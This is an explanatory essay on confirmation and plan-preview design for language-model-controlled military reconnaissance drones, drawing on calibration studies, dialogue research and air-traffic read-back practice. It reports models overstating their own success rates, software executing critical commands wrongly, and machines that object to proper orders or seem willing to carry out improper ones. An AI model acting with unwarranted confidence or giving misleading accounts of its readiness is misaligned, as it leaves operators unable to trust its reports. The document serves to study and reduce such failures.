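- Above the upper threshold, it executes the command, unless the action is on a list of critical ones such as aborting the mission. Those always require confirmation.

The software also rejects commands that make no sense at the time, such as an order to land a drone that isn't flying, and prompts the operator to choose a drone if several fit the command.

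The researchers compared two versions of the language model. One had instructions to repair transcription errors from context, for example turning "drone too" into "drone two" or "Sophie" into "show feed". Each repair lowered the confidence score by at least 0.1, to make a query more likely. They ran 10,000 iterations, leaving out some target names and changing some harmless commands into critical ones.

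| Sound | Action and target both correct, without repair | With repair | Critical commands wrongly executed, without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 42.5% | 62.9% | 41.4% | 15.3% |
| Clean | 50.6% | 70.5% | 32.0% | 7.4% |

Repair helped a great deal, but the software still wrongly executed some critical commands, even with clean sound. The researchers aimed for a rate of such errors close to zero. Without repair, the software also wrongly executed non-critical commands at rates of 22.2% in noise and 13.4% in clean sound.

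The policy requires someone to confirm each critical command, yet some were still wrongly executed, probably because the test covered speech synthesis, transcription and interpretation, with no operator to answer. If so, the rates measure how often the software would have asked a person to confirm a wrong critical command, which the person might have refused. The policy can also miss critical commands, because it checks whether an action is critical only after the software has interpreted it. If the software interprets "abort" as "status", no one is asked to confirm the command. The model also confused "abort", which sends a drone home or lands it, with "suspend", which makes it hover.

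The study's intervention rates, the share of commands the software queried because its confidence was low, included 9.1% without repair and 13.5% with it. But even in the best condition, the software got the action or target wrong in 29.5% of commands. Even if every query in the 13.5% had been about a wrong interpretation, more than half of the errors would have gone unqueried, so low confidence scores evidently didn't flag most of the mistakes.

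The speech was synthesised from 14 voice samples with 11 accents, and even people found some of it hard to understand. The error rates may be higher than an operator would get with a good microphone. But a frightened operator may speak less clearly than a synthesiser and may not use the expected phrases. The percentages therefore predict field performance poorly, though the comparison between the two versions is more informative because both handled the same kinds of speech.

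It makes sense to always confirm critical commands when waiting is safe, but an abort may be urgent. A designer could make the drone hover while it waits for confirmation, if it is safe to hover there. The operator would then have time to correct a mistake before the mission ended.

### When confidence does not track correctness

All these methods need an estimate of p, and most get it from the machine. That estimate should be calibrated, meaning that readings with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. It should also discriminate, meaning that correct readings tend to get higher scores than wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can be calibrated without discriminating. For example, a machine that reads 95% of orders correctly and reports 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated on average,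 but its score can't help anyone choose which orders to check.

One way to estimate a model's confidence is to run it ten times and count how often it gives the same answer. Derner found that the ten answers were often unanimous, so all of those cases got the same estimated chance of being right. For two of the six model configurations, that estimate was below the threshold for execution, so a system using the vote alone never executed a clear instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk fixed this.

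Calibration has been poor in many recent tests. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three leading models of the time review their own solutions to 100 programming tasks. The models predicted average success rates of 61% to 77%, when the true rates were 22% to 35%. Their estimates were only slightly better than chance at separating successes from failures. Estimates made before starting the task did this slightly better for all three models, perhaps because seeing a plausible solution raises a model's confidence even when the solution is wrong, but the differences were not statistically significant. If the effect is real, a machine should check an order for ambiguity before drafting a plan.

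Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of them were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried among other text. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that two were better calibrated than its human tester, but newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. More reasoning effort generally improved calibration in that test. But REVOIR's comparison agents asked less often as effort rose, so better calibration may not lead to better decisions about when to ask unless designers tie those decisions to the model's confidence.

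Small models, which suit drones with poor radio links, may be more overconfident than large ones. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on computer tasks from the description alone. Two small models overestimated their success by 22 to 41 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15 for a much larger one. The Mälardalen team used a different small model, but this result is a reason to distrust its scores until someone has checked them.

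Most of this evidence concerns whether a model can finish a task or answer a question, not whether it has understood an order. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two simulations and had models report their uncertainty about the request separately from their confidence in the next action. This helped models ask at the right times, but the best uncertainty threshold for asking varied widely. On household tasks, GPT-5.1 sought clarification on 62% of the incomplete requests at the lowest threshold and under 4% at the highest. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did best at the highest threshold, where it sought clarification on 98% of them with fewer needless questions. On shopping tasks, even at its best setting, GPT-5.1 sought clarification on only one incomplete request in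 eight, and most of its questions were about complete requests. A threshold that works for one model or job may therefore be useless for another.

Overconfidence matters most near the threshold. In the river example, a machine that reports 99% confidence will skip confirmation because the expected saving is only 0.42 minutes. If such readings are right only 82% of the time, confirmation would save 7.6 minutes on average.

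Designers can correct overconfidence by comparing past scores with results and replacing "99%" with the actual success rate of past orders with that score. This works well if new orders resemble the old ones, but Derner cites evidence that such corrections made calibration worse in about a third of cases when researchers applied them to a new domain. The corrections also leave discrimination unchanged, because orders that shared a score before still share one afterward.

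It also takes a lot of data to justify skipping confirmation. In the river example, the machine's chance of error has to be below 1.2%. To be 95% confident of that, an operator would need to see the machine interpret about 250 similar orders in a row correctly. If a misreading were ten times as harmful, the operator would need to see about 2,500. Few units will have such records for their most serious orders, so it makes more sense to identify those orders by their consequences and always confirm them.

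Operators could check a random sample of the routine orders that the machine is confident about. This would reveal errors that the confidence score misses and show when a change of terrain, accent or software has made old figures unreliable. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that agents must keep consulting an expert at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, which gives some theoretical support for continuing these checks indefinitely.

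## Asking a question or restating the plan

A machine that stops to confirm an order can ask a clarifying question or restate its reading. For the river order, it might ask, "The stretch upstream of the bridge, or the north bank?" Or it might shade the upstream stretch on a map, list the other settings beside it and wait for approval. A question makes the operator supply an answer, while a restatement relies on the operator to notice any errors. Approach controllers, who have the same task when pilots read back instructions, missed about four in ten wrong read-backs. But a restatement can reveal errors the software had no reason to ask about.

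### Torn, confident or sharing a mistake

Suppose the software gives the upstream stretch a 55% chance and the north bank 45%. If operators answer such questions correctly 98% of the time, asking leaves a 2% chance of watching the wrong place. If the software instead displays the likelier reading, it will be wrong 45% of the time. Operators who catch 70% of those errors will still approve the wrong place in 13.5% of cases. They would have to catch about 96% for the restatement to do as well as the question. These figures are invented, but when two readings are almost equally likely, a short question will usually work better because it doesn't depend on the operator noticing a mistake. The question has to name both readings, because "Do you mean the river north of the bridge?" would get a "yes" whichever one the commander meant.

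Suppose the software is 97% confident that "0600" means local time, but the commander meant UTC. Software that asks only when it is unsure won't ask. If it instead displays "until 0600 local (0300 UTC)", the commander has a chance to notice that the aircraft will leave three hours early. The software might misread 50 of every 1,000 orders it is confident about. Asking only when unsure would expose none of these errors. If it restated every order, operators would catch 35 at the same 70% catch rate, but they would also have to read 950 correct restatements, which would probably lower that rate.

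A designer could also require the software to ask about the time zone, however confident it is. This works well for the few settings that often cause trouble, but a designer can't write a question for every word of every order, or for misreadings that nobody foresaw.

The third case is a false belief that the machine and the operator share. Suppose both rely on a map that is two years old, and the village has since spread half a kilometre along the bank. The machine isn't uncertain about the village's location, so it doesn't ask. It displays a 500-metre limit around the old outline, and the operator approves it because it matches what the operator believes. The aircraft then fly over houses that the commander wanted them to avoid. The operator would have approved the same display if the map had been right, so the approval is no evidence that the map is accurate. Only a source outside the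 conversation could reveal the error, such as a recent photograph or a person who has been there.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

Designers of telephone information systems had to choose between two styles of restatement long before drones took spoken orders. In explicit confirmation, the system restates a value and asks whether it is right, as in "So you want to travel to Amsterdam?" In implicit confirmation, the system includes the value in its next question, as in "When do you want to travel to Amsterdam?" The implicit style saves a turn when the value is correct.

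In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues studied 120 calls to two Dutch train timetable systems. In one call, a passenger asked to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked what day they wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum. The passenger ignored the question, gave a time of 8 o'clock and repeated both stations. The system then asked about a trip to Utrecht at 8 in the morning. The passenger had to explain that they meant Reuver, at 8 in the evening.

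"In the morning" is a small example of a confident misreading. The passenger had not specified morning or evening, so the system filled in a default without asking. The passenger found out only because the next question happened to mention it. Callers reacted to wrong defaults much as they did to misheard words, which is encouraging if operators are to correct settings that were never in their orders.

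Callers found wrong implicit confirmations harder to deal with than wrong explicit ones. Their replies to the implicit ones averaged 7.1 words, compared with 3.4 for the explicit ones. They also used unusual word order more often, as in "Where I want to go to is Amsterdam". Krahmer and colleagues suggest this is because the caller has to reject an assumption in the question and may have to answer the question as well. Even so, 92% of the spoken replies to wrong implicit confirmations contained a correction.

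Software can also fail to recognise an objection. Although explicit confirmations asked a yes-or-no question, only 57% of spoken replies to wrong ones contained "no" or an equivalent. Another 6% contained "yes", because the caller was accepting the part that was right. After wrong implicit confirmations, 15% contained a "no", and in three of the 29 cases the caller said nothing. Three cases are few, but they are a reason not to treat an operator's silence as consent.

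The study's figures describe how people object once they have noticed an error. They don't show how often each style lets errors through, because the analysis left out exchanges in which callers accepted a wrong result. The two systems also differed in voice and sentence length, so the confirmation style may not explain all of the differences in the figures.

*A comparison of confirmation styles for error handling* (Sagawa, Mitamura and Nyberg, 2004) found that users preferred a single confirmation at the end when the system had made no errors, but explicit confirmation when it had. *Metrics for Evaluating Dialogue Strategies in a Spoken Language System*, an earlier comparison of two systems, found that the one using implicit confirmation needed more turns to repair mistakes. These experiments compared ways of restating an order, so they don't settle whether a restatement works better than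 a question that offers two readings.

A correction is also a new order that the machine can mishear. Swerts, Litman and Hirschberg (2000), in *Corrections in spoken dialogue systems*, found that systems misrecognised corrections more often than other speech. People often over-articulate when they repeat themselves, which makes their speech less like the speech the recogniser was built to handle. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study in which the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after a failed one. Newer systems can still fail this way. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a user who spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system then wrote "Zoe". In its other example, targeted questions reduced the share of wrong words in a passage from 41% to 2.4%. A drone control station should therefore restate any correction before acting on it. Letting the operator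 fix the error by hand would also help, for instance by dragging the patrol line to the other stretch of river.

Krahmer and colleagues suggest starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when there are signs of trouble. They trained a program to detect trouble from features of each exchange, such as whether the caller confirmed or corrected a value. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that there was no problem. People had labelled those features by hand, but a later version using features available to a working system reached 90%. This approach suits the flight to Bridge 3, which both readings of the order require. The station could announce "Heading for the upstream stretch" at take-off and demand an explicit answer if the operator hesitated or objected, but it would miss any mistake the operator hadn't noticed.

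### KnowNo

KnowNo was an influential attempt to make robots ask only when they need to. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) describe a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. The robot should ask which bowl the person means.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next actions, and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then scores the options as if answering a multiple-choice test. These scores may be badly calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set the score below which an option can safely be discarded.

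To do this, researchers collect examples, 400 in the paper, and label the correct action in each. For every example they calculate

nonconformity = 1 − (score the model gave the correct action)

and sort the results from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, the basic method takes the 381st of the 400 values, and the paper then makes the cut-off slightly more cautious because 400 examples are only a sample. If the chosen value is 0.85, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.15, and asks the person to choose if more than one remains.

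With that cut-off, scores of 0.55 for the upstream stretch and 0.40 for the north bank would trigger a question. If the north bank scored 0.97 and the upstream stretch 0.02, the aircraft would go to the north bank without asking. That choice could be wrong, because the guarantee covers only 95% of cases, and only if new orders resemble the examples. If the correct action is missing from the remaining options, a person who is shown several wrong ones can stop the robot, but when only one wrong option remains, the robot acts before anyone sees it. A lower error target reduces these confident misreadings only by making the robot ask more often.

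In Ren and colleagues' tests, KnowNo needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. Its guarantee about how often tasks are completed assumes that the person always helps accurately. If a robot asked about 40% of its orders and people answered a tenth of those questions wrongly, its success rate could fall by up to 4 percentage points, from 95% to about 91%.

### Users who answer badly or change their minds

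Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, object that KnowNo decides when to ask without considering whether the question is easy to answer. Their robot has to work out which of several similar objects a person wants. It calculates how much uncertainty it would remove by asking about each feature, such as colour, shape or material, and asks about the most useful one. If two features are equally useful, it picks the one that people find easier to remember, based on a survey of 1,200. The method identified the right object 88.5% of the time in a test of 120 scenes, but the test covered only the first question. For the river order, "Upstream or the north bank?" is easier to answer than a question offering two sets of grid coordinates, though both questions would separate the readings equally well.

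Some questions can't be reduced to two options, such as where trucks are likely to cross. Porfirio, Roberts and Hiatt (2025), in *Uncertainty Expression for Human-Robot Task Communication*, tested three ways for people to tell a robot where an object might be. Users could assign exact probabilities to points on a map, paint a heat map or rank the likely places. Ranking was quicker and easier to use than setting exact probabilities, and painting was the least accurate. A commander could probably rank three crossing points in a few seconds, while giving each a percentage would take longer and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

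Asking more questions doesn't guarantee better results. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of an agent handling retail tasks. Its reward was

(1/L) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)]

where L is the length of the written goal. A question scored well if the answer made the user's true goal look more probable than before. The simulated user gave out information only in response to specific, relevant questions, because otherwise the model could have earned rewards with vague ones.

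Without questions, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks, averaged over retail and airline tests. With an untrained questioner, which asked 4.2 questions per task, success fell slightly to 14.9%. With the trained questioner, which asked 1.3 per task, it rose to 17.8%. When the researchers instead rewarded questions that another language model judged good, success dropped to 13.2%, so a question can evidently sound sensible without helping the agent complete the task. Across five agents, the trained questioner raised success by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. REVOIR, which estimates a question's value before asking it, addresses the same problem without this training.

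*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Drift-Bench++, a benchmark with more difficult simulated users, who leave out details, state things wrongly, lose patience and change their goals without saying so. Each question uses up some patience, and a rejected proposal uses up more. When patience runs out, the agent has to act on what it knows. A question can also make a user change their mind. If the machine asked whether to report boats, for example, a commander might realise that the supplies could come by barge.

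Zhang and colleagues compared seven published methods of asking questions with an agent that never asked, all using the same language model.

| Test | Success without asking | Success with the seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 45.6–56.0% |
| Retail service | 49.9% | 62.3–70.2% |
| Airline service | 46.6% | 51.1–59.0% |

Asking helped most in the two service tests, where an agent changes orders or bookings and a misunderstanding has larger consequences. In the shopping test, one method did worse than not asking, and each of the seven methods uncovered less than half of the users' hidden requirements, so an agent can ask questions and still not learn much of what the user wants.

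The heavier penalty for rejected proposals is a rule of the benchmark, so it isn't evidence that people dislike wrong restatements more than questions. But real users do cause the problems that the benchmark simulates. Zhang and colleagues also examined 16,596 sessions from a commercial agent platform. Where two judges agreed, 23.7% of sessions showed some mismatch between the request and what the user wanted, and these sessions needed more work and got lower scores.

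On the river mission, silent changes can make an answer out of date. A commander who says "cars and trucks" at midnight may hear about the barges at 0200 and forget to tell the machine. A question at the start can't catch this, but a short restatement at each change of shift might, such as "Still reporting cars and trucks, not boats".

### Clearer instructions and later feedback

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, measured how much nearly perfect clarification could help an agent. They ran each task three times in OSWorld, a set of computer tasks such as editing documents and using websites. In one condition, they rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success. In another, the agent could retry a failed task up to five times, and a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. A third condition allowed retries without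 the explanation.

Each cell shows the average success rate, followed in brackets by the share of tasks on which all three runs succeeded.

| Model | Original instructions | Clarified instructions | Retries only | Retries with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% (45.4%) | 68.1% (57.6%) | 64.5% (55.7%) | 73.0% (63.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% (61.2%) | 73.1% (67.3%) | 73.2% (66.8%) | 77.4% (70.6%) |
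| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% (35.7%) | 55.5% (38.2%) | 62.3% (49.6%) | 72.7% (63.4%) |

Clarified instructions helped all three models, and retries with feedback helped more. But the rewritten instructions drew on the script that graded the tasks, and the feedback drew on signals from the evaluation. Real operators have neither, and they can misunderstand their own needs, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to what operators should expect. Newer models have since overtaken these three and may gain more or less from clarification.

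The difference between the last two columns is the fairest measure of the feedback's effect, because both allowed extra attempts. Feedback raised average success by 4 to 10 percentage points. Some ambiguities become apparent only once work has begun, so a question or restatement at the start cannot resolve them. An agent can usually try again after putting the wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but trial and error would be a poor way to learn what "keep clear of the village" means.

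Even with clarified instructions, GPT-5 failed to complete 42% of tasks in all three runs. If an operator answers every question correctly and the aircraft still make mistakes, asking more questions about the order may not fix the problem.

### What a question takes for granted

Asking "Upstream or the north bank?" suggests that the machine has read the rest of the order correctly. An operator who answers "upstream" may assume that the end time and the distance from the village are also settled, even if the machine has assigned high confidence to the wrong time zone. The simplest fix is to restate the other settings below the question, so that the operator can check them while answering it.

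A question can also mislead the operator, because when a robot asks for clarification of an improper order, people may think it would comply, as the roboticists Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams found. Suppose an operator tells the aircraft to dive at the people by the bridge and scare them off. If the machine asks, "The people on the road or on the bank?", it appears to accept the task and lack only a detail. It might still refuse, because many designs resolve ambiguity before they check whether an action is permissible.

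Jackson and Williams later proposed that the robot check every possible reading of an order before asking which one is meant. If all of them are improper, the robot should object instead. If only one is improper, it can rule that one out and ask about the rest. The same check makes sense for restatements, since displaying the dive with an "Approve" button probably implies, at least as strongly as a question does, that the machine is willing to carry it out. The check depends on the machine recognising improper orders, though, and a machine that objects to proper ones will waste time and may teach operators to ignore its objections.

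### Choosing a form

| Situation | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The software is torn between the upstream stretch and the north bank | A question naming both, above a restatement of the other settings | The operator can answer in seconds and still see what the machine assumed |
| The software is confident, and an error would be hard to undo | An explicit restatement with exact values, such as "0600 local (0300 UTC)" | The software won't ask, so the operator has to be able to see the error |
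| The software is confident, and the operator is watching and can easily redirect the aircraft | An implicit restatement while the aircraft proceed | It saves time when the reading is right, and a correction costs little |
| Orders often omit the same setting, such as the time zone | A compulsory question | It doesn't depend on the software noticing its own uncertainty |
| The operator has just corrected the machine by voice | An explicit restatement of the correction, with a way to change it by hand | Speech recognisers often mishear corrections |
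| The commander's needs may change during the night | A short restatement at set times | An answer given at midnight may be wrong by 0200 |
| One reading of the order is improper | An objection to that reading, then a question about any others | A question about all of them could imply willingness to comply |
| The operator and the machine rely on the same old map | A check against a recent, independent source | Both would agree on the same mistake |

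## What a plan preview should show

A restatement shows how the machine interpreted an order. A plan preview adds the routes, timings, assignments and expected results that the planner produced from that interpretation. One screen can show both, but how much an operator can learn from it depends first on where the software gets its information.

### Taking the values from the machine

The software should generate the restatement from the specification the machine will execute, because a paraphrase of the operator's words can look right even when the planner is using different values. If the end-time field holds 0300 UTC, the screen should show "until 0600 local (0300 UTC)", however the operator phrased the order.

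Fixed templates are safer for translating the specification into plain language than a language model, which may drop or round a value. Displaying the raw specification would be just as faithful, but most operators will need a translation because people make mistakes when they check formal notation. The preview may also need data from several sources. If each aircraft stores its own lost-link route, a preview based only on the planner's specification will omit that route.

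Aircrews who attack targets near friendly troops already read values back from their equipment. *Close Air Support* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014) distinguishes two methods of attack. In a bomb-on-target attack, the crew has to find the target or a mark near it. In a bomb-on-coordinate attack, the weapon goes to a set of coordinates, and the crew may never see what is there. Every aircraft that will release a weapon in a bomb-on-coordinate attack must read the target's elevation and location back from the aircraft's system or the weapon itself. In a bomb-on-target attack, only the lead aircraft must do so, unless the controller asks the others to. The stricter rule thus applies when nobody in the aircraft will look at the target and notice a mistake, as is also true of an uncrewed aircraft.

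Crews are not allowed to change the coordinates after reading them back, because the controller would then have checked numbers that are no longer in the weapon. The procedure can reveal a mistyped digit but, like any read-back, it cannot reveal an error in the controller's original numbers.

### The altitude a pilot has selected

The manual gives no figures for how many errors this finds, but air traffic control has some for a similar check. A level bust occurs when an aircraft leaves the altitude its controller cleared it to fly at. Edmunds (2010) reported in *Mode S* that NATS, the main British air traffic control company, had recorded about 400 level busts in the previous year. In 2008, by far the most common cause was a pilot who read back the correct altitude but then did not follow it.

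In December 2005, NATS began showing controllers at its London terminal centre the altitude that each crew had entered in the autopilot panel. In one case, a controller cleared an airliner to descend to 13,000 feet, saw 11,000 on the display and queried it. In another, a controller mistakenly gave a climb instruction to the wrong one of two aircraft with similar call signs, and noticed the error when that aircraft's selected altitude changed on the display.

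NATS chose three causes of level busts that the display ought to prevent: a correct read-back followed by a wrong action, a wrong read-back, and a read-back from the wrong aircraft. The risk from these causes, measured by the severity of the resulting level busts, fell by 63% between 2005 and 2006. The display may not explain the whole drop, because NATS was also running a campaign to make pilots and controllers more aware of the problem. But traffic was growing, and controllers received no other new support tools.

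Bezzina, in *Another tool in the kit*, found two or three European air traffic organisations that had introduced such a display. All reported significantly fewer level busts, with a drop of about 25% in some cases. This is compatible with the London figure, which covers only the causes that the display was meant to address and gives more weight to severe events. Neither figure comes from a controlled trial, but together they are a good reason to show people the setting as well as the read-back.

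An aircraft may still not fly at the altitude shown on the display. NATS found no case in which the display differed from the altitude the crew had set, but it found 35 in which the autopilot failed to level off there. Pilots flying by hand may also depart from the selected altitude. Altimeters work from air pressure, so a crew that selects the correct altitude can still fly at the wrong height if it enters the wrong pressure. NATS therefore announced that, from November 2010, London controllers would also see an indication of the pressure setting for descending aircraft.

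A display also helps only if someone looks at it. IFALPA's *Downlink of pilot selected levels*, a position paper from the international pilots' federation, describes systems that alert the controller automatically if the selected altitude differs from the cleared one. This works because the controller has already entered the cleared altitude as a number. A drone station could check "four aircraft" in the same way, but not "keep clear", which contains no number to compare. It could still compare the machine's settings with each other and warn the operator if a lost-link route crosses a village that every other route avoids.

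### Two models of what to include

Agent transparency is the extent to which an interface lets a person see what an automated agent is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a three-level model of it, usually called SAT. Its structure comes from Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive the elements of a situation, understand what they mean together and project what will happen next.

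- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions, such as "Patrol upstream from Bridge 3".
- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it has considered, such as "Route bends west to stay 500 metres from the village".
- **Level 3** covers projected outcomes, the likelihood of success and any uncertainty, such as "Headwind may bring the last aircraft home before 0600".

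In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before, but an interface can display any of the SAT levels without the others. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed actions and the projected outcome. Showing the reasoning as well, though, can help the operator catch misreadings. An operator who sees "500 metres" may assume that the commander chose the distance, while "500 metres (default)" shows that the commander didn't specify one.

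Transparency is meant to help operators trust a machine as much as its reliability warrants. Chen and colleagues stress that showing more information should lower trust if the machine is unreliable. A preview of a bad plan therefore succeeds if the operator refuses the plan.

SAT places uncertainty with the projections, which is a weakness for a plan preview. A designer who followed it literally might show the machine's doubts about the weather but not its doubts about whether "north of" meant the north bank. The doubt about the wording matters more, because even a perfect forecast is useless if it covers the wrong stretch of river.

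*Being Transparent about Transparency* (Lyons, 2013), a paper from the US Air Force's research office, proposed a broader scheme. Four of its "models" cover what a robot should communicate about itself and its surroundings, and two cover what it should communicate about the person and the team.

| Lyons's model | What it covers | Nearest SAT level | Example for the river order |
|---|---|---|---|
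| Intentional | The robot's purpose and general rules, including when it might override a person | Partly level 1 | An aircraft that loses its link flies home |
| Task | Its goals, progress, capabilities and errors | Level 1, and some of level 3 | Watch the upstream stretch, with poorer detection in fog |
| Analytical | How it makes decisions | Level 2 | The planner takes the village's outline from an old map |
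| Environment | Terrain, weather, threats and time limits | Level 2 | There is a strong westerly wind |
| Teamwork | Who is responsible for what, and how much autonomy the robot has | None | The operator decides whether to follow trucks that stop |
| Human state | The person's workload, emotions and fatigue | None | The operator has been on duty for 14 hours |

The last two rows have no counterpart in the original version of SAT. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later version in which people and agents share their goals, reasoning and projections with each other. It draws partly on Lyons's ideas about dividing the work.

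SAT is the better guide to checking a plan's consequences because, unlike Lyons, it has a separate category for projections, and a gap in coverage at 0200 is easiest to see in a projection. But a designer using only SAT could forget to show who decides what, or how the aircraft behave when nobody is in contact with them. Lyons suggests that operators can learn a robot's purpose and way of reasoning in training. Training makes sense for the general rule that aircraft fly home when they lose contact, but the route home depends on the mission, so it should appear on the screen.

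Both schemes list kinds of information, but not which of a planner's hundreds of settings the preview should show. A practical test is whether the operator would have refused the plan if the setting had a different plausible value. The time zone passes this test, but the brightness of the navigation lights probably doesn't, unless the aircraft have to stay hidden.

### Text, maps, timelines, simulations and lists

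No single format exposes every misreading of the river order.

| Format | What it can expose | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Short text | The wrong objects to report, or the wrong response to an event | The exact area, and anything the sentence leaves out |
| Map | The wrong bank, or a route over the village | The wrong time zone, or trucks on the reporting list without boats |
| Timeline | All four aircraft refuelling at once, or leaving too early | The wrong bank |
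| Simulated run | Clashes between aircraft, or a bad response to an event in the run | Responses to events that nobody simulated |
| List of filled-in settings | The time zone, default values and empty fields | Sensible values that combine into a bad plan |

A preview of a reconnaissance mission can show the plan on a map. Chen and colleagues note that lines on a map work well for routes and no-fly zones but less well for abstract constraints. They describe a prototype control station, FLEX-IT, that draws proposed routes as dashed lines and makes them solid once the operator confirms the plan. This stops anyone from mistaking a proposal for an approved route. They also pass on a suggestion to draw a dashed line from an aircraft that has lost contact to wherever its programming will send it. A preview could draw that line before take-off, when the operator can still change it.

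Maps can show some consequences too. Cha, Barnes and Chen (2019), in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs*, describe a drone display that shades the ground each aircraft will cover and leaves unshaded any part it lacks the battery power to reach. On the river, an operator could see at a glance that no aircraft would cover the last kilometre before the weir.

People may overlook information shown on a map. Researchers tested a simplified display based on IMPACT, the Air Force's prototype control station, and noticed that participants made little use of its map. For the next experiment, they added information to the map. They also replaced separate pie charts, which participants had to examine one at a time, with a single chart that showed two possible plans on shared scales for time, coverage, fuel endurance and capability. A text panel gave the reasons for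 the recommendation, the predicted results and any assumptions the software had made to fill gaps in its information.

A timeline can give each aircraft its own row, as Chen and colleagues suggest, with the length of each bar showing how long a task will take. An operator would easily notice four refuelling bars in the same column, but would have to compare four start times and four durations to find the same problem in a list. The timeline needs local time along one edge and UTC along the other, or it will hide the time-zone error just as a map does.

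A simulated run shows both place and time, so an operator could watch all four aircraft leave the river together. But watching it takes longer than reading a timeline, and it usually shows only one way the night could go. As in a rehearsal, the route over the village will appear only if someone thinks to simulate a lost link, whereas a list of settings can include that route every time.

Lists are dull but good for showing values that nobody chose. However, each line can look reasonable on its own even when the plan as a whole is wrong. An operator also can't check "Area: north" without knowing which area the planner will use for "north", so the list has to point to a shaded area on the map.

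Previews also have to show uncertainty, and percentages do this poorly. Cha and colleagues point out that a change from 95% to 99% looks small, although the odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1. They report that marking an outcome as uncertain was useful even without a number, especially if the display gave the cause, such as unknown road conditions. "Time zone not stated, local assumed" is therefore likely to help more than "87% confident", because the operator can see what to correct.

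### What to put first

An operator may read only the first few lines of a plan preview before deciding, so the sequence of steps matters. Listing them chronologically is natural, but the first steps may be the same under every reading of the order, in which case they won't reveal a misreading.

Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, developed a way to choose which steps to describe first. Their software keeps a model of the plans that the user thinks the robot might have. In simplified form, it scores each message as

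information = log₂ [P(message | actual plan) / average P(message | plans the user thinks possible)]

Suppose the user thinks the upstream stretch and the north bank are equally likely. "Fly to Bridge 3" would be part of either plan, so the fraction is 1 and the score is zero. "Turn upstream at the bridge" belongs to only one plan, so the fraction is 1/0.5 and the message scores one bit, which is enough to settle which of the two is meant.

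The researchers tested this with ten people and 12 simulated warehouse scenarios. In each, a robot planned to collect two coloured objects and leave by one of three doors, sometimes recharging on the way. Participants saw a growing list of the robot's planned actions and tried to pick its goal from three options. The list appeared in chronological order, in reverse order or with the most informative actions first.

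When the most informative actions came first, participants reached a hit rate of 0.85 after seeing about 20% of the plan, or roughly two actions. To do as well, they needed to see about half the plan in reverse order and almost all of it in chronological order. For one plan, the chronological list began with "I will navigate to the central corridor", while the list ordered by informativeness began with the two objects the robot would grab and the door it would leave by.

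The difference from chronological order was large enough to be convincing even with ten participants, though the evidence against reverse order was weaker (p = 0.04). But the participants were working out what an unfamiliar robot was doing and hadn't given it an order, so the study doesn't show whether they would have noticed that the robot had misread one. Like REVOIR, the method also can't allow for a reading that is missing from its list.

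An operator who recognises the mission after two lines of a preview may stop reading before checking the plan. It therefore makes sense to start with the details that distinguish the likely readings of the order, then show anything that could do serious harm, such as the lost-link route, even if it tells the operator little about the goal.

### A one-screen preview for the river order

The preview below assumes that the mission starts at 2300 local time. A map fills the left half of the screen. It shows the area to watch as shaded, routes as dashed lines and lost-link routes in red. The numbered lines are on the right, and a timeline with a row for each aircraft runs along the bottom. The software takes every value from the planner or the aircraft and shows its source.

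| On the screen | Source of the value | Misreading it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch the river upstream of Bridge 3, as far as the weir (shaded on map) | Interpreted from "north of" | The north bank, or the wrong bridge |
| 2. Stay until 0600 local (0300 UTC) | Time zone not stated, local assumed | A commander who meant UTC |
| 3. WARNING: if Aircraft 3 loses its link, it flies home over the village | Stored on Aircraft 3 | A preset route that ignores "keep clear" |
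| 4. WARNING: no aircraft over the river from 0200 to 0240 (red on timeline) | Calculated from the plan | A plan that treats continuous coverage as optional |
| 5. Report cars and trucks moving south. Do not report boats or stopped vehicles | Default for "vehicles" | Supplies that come by barge, or trucks that unload short of the bridge |
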